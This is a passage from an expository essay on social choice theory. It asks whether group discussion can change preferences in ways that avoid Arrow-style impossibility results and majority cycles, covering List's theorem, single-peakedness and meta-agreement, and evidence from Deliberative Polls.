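The third kind is debate, which is path independent. Two people take turns choosing a position and an argument for it, under the same restriction as before. They want exactly opposite things, remember everything, and plan ahead perfectly. Suppose a wife ranks the sports car first, the sedan second, and the minivan third, and her husband ranks them in reverse. If she starts by proposing the sports car for its performance, he can reply with the sedan for its fuel economy, and the cost argument will eventually lead them to the minivan. So she uses up the cost argument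 herself by proposing the minivan. He then uses up the performance argument by proposing the sports car, because otherwise she could get the result she wants. Only the fuel economy argument remains, and it leads them to the sedan.

Chung and Duggan prove that the starting position never affects the result of such a debate. To find the result, we line up the arguments' top choices in one participant's order of preference. With an odd number of arguments, the debate ends at the middle one. With an even number, there may be two in the middle, and the person who speaks first gets the one they prefer. Chung and Duggan think debate justifies its result better than the other kinds of discussion, partly because both sides make fair concessions.

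The fairness depends on how people count the arguments. Suppose the husband adds two more, the price of insurance and the price of repairs, and the minivan ranks first on both. It now ranks first on three of the five arguments, and the debate settles on it. People would need a separate rule to decide whether these are new arguments or parts of the cost argument. The participants also don't need to have changed their minds about which car they prefer. They agree only that there is nothing left to argue, so debate achieves path independence without bringing their preferences closer together.

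### When the group has agreed on the order

If a committee fixes the order of votes before anyone knows how people will rank the options, nobody can have designed the order to favour a particular result, and the members may reasonably feel bound by it. They also lose less than it may seem, because an option that beats every other by majority will win successive votes in any order. The order matters only when a majority would prefer some other option to whatever the committee chose.

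The order still gives some options an advantage. If the first vote is always between A and B, C has to win only one vote. Among the 216 possible profiles for three people and three options, C wins in 80, and A and B win in 68 each. This advantage is small in any one decision, but it could matter if C were always the existing law and the same people always benefited from keeping it.

The committee also has to agree on an order early, because once people know one another's rankings, choosing an order amounts to choosing an option. In the cycle, a majority would prefer an order that leads to A over one that leads to B, one that leads to B over one that leads to C, and one that leads to C over one that leads to A, so a vote on the order would reproduce the cycle. The members could still draw lots, which would be fair to all three.

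Sometimes there is a good reason for a particular order. List suggests that some propositions may have logical priority over others, and that a court or government may need to honour earlier decisions because of precedent, cost or credibility. A government that settles taxes before spending because it promised voters not to raise them can give the losing side a reason for that order, which it could not do if it had chosen the order by lottery.

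But agreement on the order doesn't justify every result. When the committee ends up with z although everyone prefers w, keeping to the order benefits nobody, so the members have good reason to add the unanimity check. Agreement also doesn't make an argument sound. The person who was unsure about national service might agree to hear about crime before freedom, but that wouldn't show that national service is justifiable. That person's initial inclinations contradict each other, and they could remove the effect of order by working out which one to give up. The members of the government have no such contradictions, so the order of their votes may still decide the result even if each of them thinks everything through.

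## Can a change of preferences itself satisfy conditions like Arrow's?

Arrow's conditions apply to a group's decision. List applied similar conditions to the discussion before the decision and asked how people's final rankings may depend on the rankings everyone starts with. He found that, with three or more options, a discussion can meet five modest-looking conditions only if nobody changes their mind.

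After such a discussion, voters can still have any profile of preferences when they vote, so Arrow's theorem applies in full to the voting rule. A discussion can therefore make the vote easier only if it breaks at least one of List's conditions.

### The five conditions

List first proved the theorem for judgments on connected propositions. In List's later review, the version for rankings has these conditions:

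- Unrestricted domain: people may start with any profile.
- Rational final rankings: everyone finishes with a complete ranking without cycles.
- Consensus preservation: if everyone starts with the same ranking, everyone keeps it.
- Minimal relevance: for each person, there is at least one case where a change in their own starting ranking, with everyone else's held fixed, would change their final ranking.
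- Pairwise independence: each person's final ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y at the start.

Consensus preservation applies only when people agree about everything. List does not require people to keep an agreement about a single pair of options, because two people who discover that they prefer A to B for incompatible reasons may both reconsider.

With only two options, a discussion can meet all five conditions and still change minds. Suppose three people discuss A and B, and everyone adopts the majority's preference. A unanimous preference stays the same, and each person's own view matters because it decides the majority when the other two disagree. Independence holds because there is only one pair of options.

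This no longer works with three options. If people with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB defer to the majority on each pair, they all end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Cycles can still arise when people are more reluctant to change their preferences. Suppose each member of a group of five reverses a preference between two options only when all four of the others disagree with it. Person 1 starts with the ranking ABC, two others with CAB and two with BCA. All four of the others prefer C to A, so person 1 switches to preferring C to A. But two of them agree with person 1 that A is better than B, and the other two agree that B is better than C, so person 1 keeps both of those preferences and ends up with a cycle.

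### Why nobody changes their mind

The theorem follows from applying Arrow's theorem to one person at a time. Person 1's final ranking depends on the whole starting profile, so a rule assigns her a final ranking for each profile. By the first two conditions, this ranking is always complete and has no cycles, so the rule has the form of a social welfare function, although the ranking is hers alone. As List puts it, she faces her own aggregation problem, since she has to reconcile other people's views with hers.

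Her rule also satisfies weak Pareto, for the same reason that discussions that always end in agreement do. If everyone starts out preferring A to B, independence requires her to rank those two as she would if everyone had started with ABC, and in that case consensus preservation requires her to rank A above B.

Arrow's theorem now applies to her rule, so there is one person whose starting preferences prevail under it in every profile. Since the rankings have no ties, person 1 always finishes with exactly that person's starting ranking. We can call that person her leader.

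Everyone else must have a leader too, though not necessarily the same one. With three people, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign leaders. In three of these, everyone follows the same leader and the discussion ends in consensus. In another, everyone copies the neighbour on the right, as in one round at the circular table.

Minimal relevance rules out all but one of the 27. If person 1 follows somebody else, her starting ranking never affects her final one. The same is true of everyone else, so each person must be their own leader and keep their starting ranking.

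Mackie observed in 2006 that public deliberation seldom seems to change anyone's mind on the matter discussed. He attributed this to the network that opinions form, which can delay or disguise the effects of persuasion. List's theorem supports the more specific claim that, if the other four conditions hold, people can change their minds only if their views on one pair of options can depend on what others think about a third option.

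### Discussing more than one pair at a time

List thinks independence is the most plausible condition to give up. He calls a discussion holistic if it breaks this condition. He compares such a discussion to scientific testing, where the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation from related ones. The bridge council's discussion was holistic, because the engineer's colleagues learned something about A from her low opinion of C.

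List also describes a holistic discussion that helps the vote. The group first finds the left-to-right order of the options that makes as many people's rankings as possible single-peaked. Anyone whose ranking doesn't fit that order then adopts a fitting ranking that changes the fewest pairs of options.

Suppose two people have the ranking ABC, two have BCA and one has CAB. Majority rule produces a cycle. If the three options are arranged on a line, a ranking fits the line when it doesn't put the middle option last. A line with B in the middle fits four people's rankings, and the other lines fit only three. The person with CAB therefore switches to CBA, the nearest ranking that fits, and majority rule now gives BCA.

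This breaks independence. If the two people with BCA had started with BAC, nobody would have ranked A last, so a line with A in the middle would have fitted everyone. The person with CAB would then have kept A above B. Yet everyone's starting preference between A and B is the same in both cases.

The disadvantage of holistic discussion is that people can sometimes gain by misstating their views. List says that, under fairly broad assumptions about what people want, honesty is always the best strategy only if the discussion satisfies both independence and a monotonicity condition, under which extra support for a view never makes anyone abandon it. He concludes that groups generally cannot have both a discussion that changes minds and a guarantee against manipulation. How much this matters depends on the group, since people may be honest even when they could gain by lying.

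### The price of the other ways out

A group could keep independence and restrict the starting profiles. Suppose three people start with the rankings ABC, BAC and CBA, which all fit the line A–B–C. They can all defer to the majority on each pair, which gives BAC, the ranking of the person in the middle. With an odd number of people, this always produces a consistent ranking if the starting rankings fit the line. But List points out that people often hold a discussion precisely because their views are so diverse, and requiring similar views beforehand seems to miss the point.

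Another possibility is to let people finish with incomplete rankings, provided that they still draw the logical consequences of their preferences. Each person must then have a fixed group of peers that includes themselves, and can keep a preference only if all those peers started with it. If people with the rankings ABC and CAB are each other's peers, both finish preferring A to B but no longer rank C against either. People can lose preferences in such a discussion but never gain any, so List thinks it may be worse than no change at all.

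Giving up minimal relevance allows people to follow leaders other than themselves. That makes sense only in special cases, such as when the leaders are experts on everything under discussion.

List also sets aside the option of giving up consensus preservation, noting that the theorem holds even without it for judgments on propositions with slightly stronger logical connections. In a related result, *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) shows that even without the requirement to preserve unanimity, a rule that combines truth-values from different perspectives must either copy one perspective or always give the same answer.

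For rankings, though, this way out is more useful than List suggests. When the villagers read the laboratory report, each of them moved A to the bottom and kept B and C in the same order. The discussion therefore satisfied independence. It also satisfied every other condition except consensus preservation, which failed when all the villagers started with the ranking ABC. So a discussion can change people's rankings one pair at a time if outside evidence can overturn a unanimous agreement.

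Finally, people's rankings after the procedure might depend on information or chance as well as on their starting rankings. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) models small groups comparing two options. In one version, stronger preferences make a side more likely to persuade the other. If one side's preferences are three times as strong in total as the other's, each person on the weaker side has a 75% chance of switching. Two groups with the same starting rankings could therefore end with different ones.

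As with Arrow's theorem, this doesn't always help. If people can still start with any rankings once we hold the evidence and every chance event fixed, the discussion must either change nobody's mind or break one of List's conditions.

Researchers in this area often use another standard, called distortion, which measures how much worse the chosen option is for the group as a whole than the best option. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026) describes earlier work in which combining discussion with a voting rule gave lower distortion. A procedure can have low distortion and still violate pairwise independence.

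### Judgments on connected propositions

In the original version of List's theorem, people accept or reject propositions instead of ranking options. They must start and finish with consistent and complete judgments, and independence applies to each proposition separately. The proof has the same structure but uses the theorem about combining judgments instead of Arrow's.

Independence is enough for rankings because the comparisons are so closely connected that, with suitable extra premises, people can reason from any one to any other. The main difference is that, for some other sets of propositions, the theorem also requires systematicity, which means that final judgments depend on starting ones in the same way for every proposition.

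The panel of climate experts shows why. The experts judge three claims: that emissions are above a threshold, that temperatures will rise if they are, and that temperatures will rise. Suppose they all end up accepting the first claim if and only if everyone accepted it at the start, and each of the others if and only if at least one person did. If they end up accepting the first two claims, then everyone accepted the first at the start and at least one person accepted the second. That person must also have accepted the third, so all the experts end up accepting it. The only other possible contradiction comes from rejecting the second claim, which in standard logic is false only if emissions are above the threshold and temperatures don't rise. But the experts end up rejecting it only if everyone rejected it at the start. In that case everyone also accepted the first claim and rejected the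 third at the start, so they all end up doing the same.

This discussion changes minds and meets all five conditions, including independence. But it breaks systematicity, because one expert can persuade everyone of some claims, whereas the first claim needs unanimous support. This difference would be hard to justify unless mistakes about emissions were especially serious.

List's example of manipulation uses the same panel. Suppose everyone defers to the majority on the two premises in turn, then accepts whatever follows from them. With the judgments in the earlier table, everyone concludes that temperatures will rise. Expert 2 accepts the first premise, about emissions, but doesn't expect temperatures to rise. If expert 2 pretends to think that emissions are below the threshold, there is a majority against that premise. The conclusion no longer follows, so the others defer to the majority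 on temperatures too, and end up agreeing with expert 2.

The same difficulty arises with numerical estimates. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a total of €2,900 billion. But €106,000 times 26 million is €2,756 billion, so if the experts all adopted the medians, each would hold three inconsistent estimates.

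Holistic discussion can avoid contradictions by letting people revise several opinions together. Slavkovik and Jamroga (2016), in *Iterative Judgment Aggregation*, propose a procedure in which everyone repeatedly takes a step towards the others, provided that it reduces their total distance from them. We can apply it to a standard example, a court that must hold a defendant liable exactly when the defendant did something and a contract prohibited it:

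| | Defendant did it | Contract prohibited it | Defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If each step can change only one answer, the judges are stuck. Judge 3 can't change any single answer without becoming inconsistent, and neither of the other judges can move closer to their colleagues overall while staying consistent.

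Slavkovik and Jamroga also consider larger steps, which people can take when there is no consistent compromise in between. Judges 1 and 2 can then each adopt judge 3's view by changing two answers at once. All three now hold the defendant liable, although two of them started out against liability.

### When better arguments always win

List's theorem doesn't depend on whether any opinion is correct. Perote-Peña and Piggins assume that one ranking is correct, and ask when discussion followed by a vote will choose that ranking's top option, whatever preferences people start with.

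As we saw earlier, at least one person starts with each of the six rankings of three options, and people with the correct view of a pair of options persuade the rest of their group. Everyone expresses their views sincerely. They form as few groups as they can, given a limit on how far the members of a group may disagree. People with the same ranking stay together. The discussion ends when no group contains any disagreement. Everyone then votes with a scoring rule, which gives one point for first place, none for last, and a fixed number from zero to one for second place. The Borda count is equivalent to giving second place half a point, and the antiplurality rule gives it a full point.

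Perote-Peña and Piggins define the persuasion cost as 1/δ, where δ is twice the number of pairs that members of a group may disagree about.

| Persuasion cost | Pairs about which group members may disagree | Procedures that always choose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | None | None |
| 1/2 | One | One order of discussion, followed by the antiplurality rule |
| 1/4 | Two | Any order of discussion, followed by any scoring rule except antiplurality |

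When the cost is infinite, nobody changes their mind, so this discussion meets all of List's conditions that apply to it. But it can't correct anyone's mistakes, and no scoring rule guarantees the right choice.

When the cost is 1/2, people who share a favourite must talk first, followed by those who agree on the worst option. If the correct ranking is ABC, everyone finishes with ABC or CAB, and the antiplurality rule chooses A. The organiser doesn't need to know the correct ranking to arrange this discussion.

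This fails if the order is reversed. If people who agree on the worst option talk first, those who put A last adopt BCA, those who put B last adopt ACB, and those who put C last adopt ABC. The ACB and ABC groups both rank A first, so they talk next and settle on ABC. The BCA group disagrees with them about two pairs, so it keeps its ranking. Nobody now ranks B last, so the antiplurality rule always wrongly chooses B.

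The successful discussion violates independence. Someone who starts with BCA finishes with ABC, and someone who starts with CBA finishes with CAB. Both start by preferring C to A, but only the second person still does at the end.

At a cost of 1/4, everyone finishes with the correct ranking, ABC. The antiplurality rule fails because nobody ranks A or B last, so those two tie. The discussion violates minimal relevance because everyone finishes with the same ranking whatever they thought before.

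In this case, a group might contain people with the rankings CAB, CBA and BCA. They all wrongly believe that C is better than A, so nobody argues against it. But they persuade one another that A is better than B and that B is better than C. Perote-Peña and Piggins assume that the members then give up their shared belief about C and A to stay consistent with these two new beliefs. People can therefore correct a unanimous mistake about one pair by discussing others.

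With four options, there is a procedure that always succeeds if members of a group may disagree about up to three of the six pairs. Perote-Peña and Piggins conjecture that there is none if the limit is lower. They show that a limit of one pair is enough if the organiser knows the correct choice and can arrange the groups accordingly, but such an organiser could tell people the answer.

All these results depend on the correct view winning every argument, however few people hold it. If a procedure always reaches the correct choice, nobody can change the result by misstating their starting ranking, as long as someone still holds each of the six rankings. But the model rules out winning an argument with false evidence, so the results don't show that the procedure is protected against a landowner with a forged laboratory report.

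### When discussion improves people's judgment but not the group's

A more recent computational study by Hendrik Siebe examines discussions in which the truth doesn't always win. It found that discussion can make individuals more accurate while making the group less accurate, according to Cozic and Roy's *Introduction* (2024) to a special issue of *Social Choice and Welfare*.

This could happen to the five people who independently compared two drugs. Each of them was right 70% of the time, and their majority was right about 84% of the time. Suppose discussion raises each person's accuracy to 80% but also makes them always agree. The majority is then right only 80% of the time, which is less often than before the discussion. In the same issue, Thomas Mulligan shows that a group may need to limit social influence to make its decisions as accurate as possible.

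Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu use more information than rankings contain, because the preferences they consider reflect both people's probabilities and how much people value each outcome. When people's probabilities differ, a group generally cannot respect every unanimous preference and also choose as a single rational person would. Billot and Qu model discussion as repeated social influence on people's attitudes and show that a unanimity condition can then select group preferences with a utilitarian form.

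Franz Dietrich and Christian List, also in the special issue, ask whether it matters if a group learns something before or after combining its members' judgments. Cozic and Roy report that Dietrich and List conclude that, for connected propositions, no rule with certain other desirable properties always gives the same result in either order.

The Borda count has a similar problem with rankings. Suppose three villagers rank the well sites BCA and two rank them CAB. C gets seven points, B six and A two, so the group ranks them CBA. If the laboratory report arrives after the vote, the group still chooses C, because A is already last. But if the villagers read the report before voting, the two who ranked the sites CAB switch to CBA. B now gets eight points and C seven, so the group chooses B, although the report contained nothing about B or C. Majority rule would put B above C both times, because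 it ignores A when comparing them, but it can produce a cycle for other starting profiles.

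## Does discussion leave preferences that majority rule can rank consistently?

Elster summed up the hope that discussion would end in unanimity, with public debate turning people's raw and possibly selfish preferences into informed ones that took account of others. Few theorists now share that hope. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, points out that people can agree about all the facts and still disagree about what to do. For example, they may accept the same forecast of how a new factory will affect a river but differ over whether the jobs are worth it. He also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that discussion among like-minded people can push different groups further apart.

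Discussion can bring people closer to agreement and still leave majority rule without a consistent ranking. Suppose two members of a group of five rank three options ABC, from best to worst, and the other three rank them CBA. The two sides disagree about every pair of options, yet majority rule gives a consistent ranking, CBA. Now suppose each of the three adopts the minority's view on one pair. Two of them come to prefer B to C, which changes their ranking to BCA, and the third comes to prefer A to B, which changes the ranking to CAB. There is less disagreement than before, since four of the five now prefer B to C and the other two pairs still divide the group three to two. But majorities now prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

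William Gehrlein, who studies how often such cycles occur, measured how similar people's rankings are in different profiles. According to List, he found that similarity makes cycles less likely, but by much less than hoped.

### Agreeing about the question

David Miller in 1992, and John Dryzek and Christian List in 2003, defended the weaker claim that discussion may lead people to agree on what they are disagreeing about, even if they never agree on an answer. For example, if everyone sees a choice as a trade-off between low taxes and good services, they can line up the options from cheapest to most generous, even if each person favours a different point on the line. List calls this meta-agreement. It should produce a single-peaked profile, in which each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction.

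The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why majority rule works for such profiles. Suppose five people have to rank five possible budgets for a library, from A, the smallest, to E, the largest:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE |
| 2 | BCDEA |
| 3 | CBDAE |
| 4 | DECBA |
| 5 | EDCBA |

All five rankings are single-peaked on the line A–B–C–D–E. Person 2's ranking qualifies even though it ranks A last and A is next to their favourite, B, because single-peakedness only restricts how people rank options on the same side of their favourite.

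Person 3's favourite, C, is in the middle, with two people's favourites on each side. If the group votes on C against D or E, persons 1, 2 and 3 vote for C, because a larger budget would be further from what they want. If it votes on C against A or B, persons 3, 4 and 5 vote for C, because a smaller budget would be further from what they want. So C beats every other option.

If we remove C, the other four options still form a line, and everyone's ranking still fits it. People's favourites are now A, B, B, D and E. The middle favourite is B, so by the same argument B beats A, D and E. If we then remove B, the middle favourite is D, which beats A and E. E beats A by three votes to two. The social ranking is therefore CBDEA. None of the five people holds this ranking, but it contains no cycle. The same steps work for any number of options.

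The number of voters must be odd. If two people have the rankings ABC and BCA, which both fit the line A–B–C, majority rule puts B above C but ties A with both. This is not a ranking, as we saw with the group of two that acted only on unanimous preferences.

Majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain if it only has to handle single-peaked profiles from an odd number of people. The line along which the options are arranged can differ from one profile to another, so a group can view one choice in terms of cost and the next in terms of safety. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which doesn't rule out a good rule for a limited range of profiles. The theorem still applies to any procedure that gives a ranking for every starting profile.

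Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that single-peakedness also protects the vote from strategic behaviour. Suppose the five people each name a favourite budget and the group adopts the middle one. Person 5, who wants the largest budget, can't raise the result by asking for more, and naming A or B would only lower it to B. List, Luskin and colleagues note in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) that Penn, Patty and a colleague challenged this result in 2011, but that the opportunities for manipulation they found involve departures from single-peaked rankings.

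People with single-peaked preferences may be far apart. If discussion left half the town wanting A and the other half wanting E, the town would be polarised, but everyone's ranking could still fit the line. Sunstein's finding is therefore compatible with what Miller, Dryzek and List claim.

### How talking might line people up

List divides the process into three steps. People first settle on a single issue that matters for the choice, then agree where each option stands on that issue. Finally, each person chooses a favourite position and forms single-peaked preferences around it.

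List and colleagues give the example of a discussion about energy. The participants may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness. They learn that coal is the cheapest and dirtiest source, wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and natural gas is somewhere between. Someone who cares most about the environment may then rank wind first, gas second and coal last, while someone who cares most about cost ranks them in reverse. Neither ranks gas last, nor does anyone who wants a compromise.

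List suggests, in simplified terms, that people often have to agree about values to take the first step, choosing the issue that matters, while they take the second by learning facts and the third by being rational. He therefore expects the first step to be the hardest. Many economists would agree. Dennis Mueller wrote in 1989 that single-peakedness is not a strong assumption once there is only one dimension, but that assuming there is only one is implausible.

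The last step may be harder than List suggests. Suppose someone thinks a good library is worth paying for but a mediocre one is a waste of money. She ranks the largest budget first and the smallest second, with the rest below. She agrees with everyone else about what the issue is and where each budget lies, and her ranking isn't irrational, but it isn't single-peaked. Meta-agreement produces single-peaked preferences only if each person also likes options less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction.

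Meta-agreement isn't necessary either. People's rankings could fit a line by coincidence, or because they copied them from politicians whose rankings do. The philosophers Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello called meta-agreement an "elusive notion" in the title of a 2013 article, and it is hard to observe. A survey can show that people's rankings fit a line, but the rankings alone don't show whether people had that line in mind.

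The mechanism doesn't have to work for everybody, however. According to studies by Richard Niemi and by Gordon Tullock and Colin Campbell, which List cites, majority rule is likely to be consistent if about 75% of people, or perhaps fewer, have rankings that fit the same line, so a few people who dislike mediocre libraries are unlikely to cause a cycle.

### When more than one thing matters

Van Mill's worry was that an open discussion might leave preferences too diverse for majority rule. Suppose three neighbours have to choose between coal, nuclear power and wind. At first they think only about cost, and they all rank coal first, nuclear second and wind third. Then one of them brings up climate change and another brings up accidents. They all learn from the discussion, but they end up giving priority to different things:

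| Main concern | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Coal | Nuclear | Wind |
| Climate | Nuclear | Wind | Coal |
| Accidents | Wind | Coal | Nuclear |

Two of the three now prefer coal to nuclear, two prefer nuclear to wind, and two prefer wind to coal. The discussion made people better informed, and in doing so turned a unanimous ranking into a majority cycle. A chair could have prevented this by forbidding mention of accidents, but van Mill thought that kind of restriction would make the result less legitimate.

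Defenders of meta-agreement can reply that they claim only that discussion tends to produce it. The neighbours might keep talking and agree that one of the three concerns matters most. The example shows only that open discussions don't have to end that way, and whether they usually do is an empirical question.

The economist Jonathan Aldred raised a similar objection in 2004, arguing that single-peakedness is very demanding and that many issues don't reduce to one dimension. Dryzek and List responded the same year with a version of the three-step account. In his later review, List adds that majority rule can be consistent under weaker conditions than single-peakedness, such as one Amartya Sen described in 1966.

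Sen's condition, value restriction, requires every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked profiles always meet it, because nobody ranks the middle option of the three last. Other profiles meet it too, including some that don't depend on arranging the options along a line.

For example, suppose a town has to rank a casino, a library and a park as uses for an empty site. Everyone ranks the casino either first or last, and both its supporters and its opponents are divided over whether the library is better than the park. The options can't be arranged on a line that makes everyone's preferences single-peaked, because the middle option would have to be nobody's last choice, and each option here is somebody's. But anyone who prefers the casino to one of the other options prefers it to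 both. With an odd number of voters, the casino therefore beats both or loses to both, and a vote between the library and the park completes the ranking.

List mentions a still more permissive condition, which Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman proposed in 1988. It requires only that the majority's preferences fit a line, even if many individuals' rankings do not.

These weaker conditions answer part of Aldred's objection, since a group can avoid cycles without reducing everything to one dimension. But the three neighbours' rankings don't meet them, because each energy source comes first, second and last once. The weaker conditions also make it harder to say what discussion contributes. List admits that it is easier to explain why discussion would lead people to share a dimension than why it would lead them to satisfy value restriction. We could expect people to love or hate a casino just as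 well before they discussed it as after.

### What happened in the Deliberative Polls

The best evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Researchers interview a random sample of the public about an issue and invite them to spend a weekend discussing it. Those who accept receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, and question panels of experts and policy makers with competing views. Moderators keep anyone from dominating, but don't steer people towards or away from consensus. At the end, the participants answer the original questions again.

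List and colleagues compared people's rankings before and after nine of these polls. The polls covered thirteen issues, and each had 132 to 343 participants. In six polls, Texans ranked ways to meet their electricity needs, and in three of these they also ranked broader goals, such as low costs and a clean environment. Australians ranked possible heads of state before the 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and Britons ranked possible changes to the monarchy. In the ninth poll, residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut ranked plans for the local airport and ways for towns to share tax revenue.

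Hundreds of rankings would almost never all fit a single line, so for each profile the researchers found the line that fitted the most people and recorded the share of people it fitted. In the group of five at the start of this section, for example, that share fell from 100% to 80%, because after the discussion a line with B in the middle fits everyone except the person with CAB.

The lowest possible share of people who fit the best line depends on the number of options. With three options, there are three different lines, one for each possible middle option. A ranking without ties fits every line except the one whose middle option it puts last, so it fits two of the three. The lines therefore fit two-thirds of people on average, and the best line must fit at least that share. With four options, each line fits 8 of the 24 possible rankings, so the minimum is one-third. With five, each line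 fits 16 of 120, and the minimum is about 13%.

The share rose on eleven of the thirteen issues, by an average of ten percentage points over all thirteen. The size of the change depended on how much public attention the issue had received before the poll:

| Earlier attention | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Some | 3 | 31% | 42% |
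| A lot | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The middle row starts lowest partly because two of its issues had five options. The researchers themselves judged how much attention each issue had received. In an earlier version of the study with the same title, List, Luskin and colleagues (2006) put three of the Texas issues in the middle group instead of the first, but the pattern was the same.

The largest change was on sharing tax revenue in New Haven, where the proportion rose from 52% to 80%. This issue had received little attention, and its four options had an obvious order, from letting each town control its own revenue to making towns share it.

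The political scientist William Riker had predicted something like this. In 1982 he argued that cycles and results such as Arrow's undermine the meaning of majority decisions. He accepted that people who share a view of the political dimension would reach a consistent result, but expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that attention is different from importance, since many important issues get little public attention and trivial ones sometimes get a lot.

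### Did people learn, or copy, or just make up their minds?

If participants had copied the rankings of politicians they liked, their preferences could have become more single-peaked without much thought. To test this, the researchers used factual questions on ten of the issues. The average proportion of correct answers rose by about 22 percentage points during the polls. The researchers divided the participants on each issue into those who knew more at the end and those who knew less. The share of people who fitted the best line rose by an average of 15 points among those who knew more and 5 points among those who knew less. The increase was larger for the better-informed group on all ten issues.

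This makes pure copying less likely, but doesn't rule it out. The researchers didn't randomly assign who would learn more, and people who follow politics closely may be good both at answering factual questions and at recognising which rankings go with which party. On the other hand, the two groups fitted their best lines almost equally well before the polls, with a gap of under 3 points that grew to about 12 points afterwards.

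On the three issues that had received the most attention, the share rose by 8 points among the better informed and fell by 11 among the rest. The Australian poll shows how such a fall can happen. Before the discussion, the best line had a directly elected president in the middle, between the Queen and a president chosen by parliament. Afterwards, the best line had the president chosen by parliament in the middle. List and colleagues reported in 2006 that 86% of the less informed fitted the old line before the discussion, while only 68% fitted the new line afterwards, up from 36%. Many people had moved to the new line, but others had not yet followed.

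The participants did not become more similar in what they wanted. The probability that two randomly chosen people had the same favourite rose on only four of the thirteen issues. In the poll for the electricity company WTU, 72% of the people who gave a single favourite among the energy policies chose energy conservation before the discussion. Only 35% did afterwards, though it was still the most popular policy. Meanwhile, the share of all participants who fitted the best line rose from 37% to 50%.

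But the same poll also shows a problem with the measure. Only 156 of the 230 participants gave a single favourite beforehand, compared with 225 afterwards. Someone without a single favourite can't count as having single-peaked preferences, so part of the increase came from people making up their minds. Among those who gave a single favourite, the share who fitted the best line fell slightly, from 55% to 51%.

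Repeating this calculation for every issue, using the figures that List and colleagues published, cuts the average increase by about half, to five points. The share rises on seven issues and falls on six. In the strongest result, revenue sharing in New Haven, the share still rises from 57% to 82%. Helping people form an opinion may be one of the most useful things a discussion does, but it is different from leading people who already have opinions to see an issue in the same terms. The evidence for this second effect is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

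### Did the discussion cause the change?

The Australian poll provides one check on whether people changed their rankings because of events in the news or because they read the briefing materials at home. Only those who attended the weekend came to favour a president chosen by parliament. The researchers also interviewed 227 people who didn't attend, once at the start and again later. A majority of them still preferred a directly elected president, and the best line stayed the same. Both results also held in a fresh sample of 3,439 people after the referendum.

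*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment in the New Haven poll. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to discuss the airport first and the other half to discuss revenue sharing first. Everyone answered the questions again after the first session, when each half had discussed only one of the two issues.

| Rise in the share who fitted the best line on revenue sharing | Discussed it first | Discussed the airport first |
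|---|---|---|
| By the end of the first session | 21 points | 7 points |
| From then until the end of the weekend | −2 points | 21 points |

The half that discussed revenue sharing first made all its improvement by the end of that session. The other half made three-quarters of its improvement in the later period, when it discussed revenue sharing too. Both halves had the same materials to read at home, so reading can't explain this difference in timing, though it may explain the 7 points. Neither half changed much when it discussed the airport. Farrar and colleagues suggest that most people had already thought about the airport, because the region's main newspaper had published 74 articles about expanding it in the previous year and only seven that mentioned revenue sharing.

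This is good evidence that organised discussion can bring preferences closer to single-peaked, but it covers only one issue. Of the 1,032 people interviewed in the New Haven area, only 133 came to the weekend. They were more educated than those who stayed away, though similar in income, gender and race. They had moderators, balanced information and experts to question, which people rarely have when they argue about politics at home. List considers it an open question whether discussion would have the same effect on other issues or across a whole electorate.

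The polls also partly answer van Mill. Their moderators let people raise what they liked and did not push them towards agreement, yet preferences on most issues became closer to single-peaked. But organisers chose the options and wrote the briefing materials in advance, which may have partly determined what the discussion was about.

None of these discussions removed a cycle, because there were no cycles before they began. On all thirteen issues, some option beat or tied with every other option both before and after discussion. Discussion changed which option did so on eight of them. The polls may have made cycles less likely, but their most visible effect was to change what the majority wanted.

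### People who are attached to their own views

Computer simulations can test discussion from many more starting profiles than researchers could find in real groups. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated people who rationally revise their rankings in response to one another and who can be indifferent between options.

Someone who likes library budgets B and C equally, and better than the others, has no single favourite, so their preferences aren't single-peaked. Their preferences can still be single-plateaued, meaning that several neighbouring options tie for first place and the person likes other options less the further they are from the tie on either side. Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that when people may express indifference, majority rule needs this condition instead of single-peakedness.

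It does matter where the ties are. Suppose nine people rank three options that lie on the line A–B–C:

- Four rank A first and are indifferent between B and C.
- Three have the ranking BCA.
- Two rank C first and are indifferent between A and B.

Nobody likes an option more for being further from their favourite, so the rankings loosely fit the line. But majority rule still produces a cycle, in which A beats B by four votes to three, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by five to four. Requiring preferences to be single-plateaued rules out this case, because people then can't be indifferent between two options on the same side of their favourite.

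In the simulations, rational discussion tended to bring people closer to single-plateaued preferences. This supports the hope that discussion helps majority rule, but not the usual explanation, which is that meta-agreement produces single-peaked preferences. Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that the reasons for expecting this do not carry over to single-plateaued preferences.

They also found that discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, whether or not they had reached meta-agreement. People with such a bias hardly change their minds, but even small concessions can create a cycle. This happened in the group of five, where three people each gave way on a single pair. If all three had adopted ABC, or if none had moved, the group would have had a consistent ranking.

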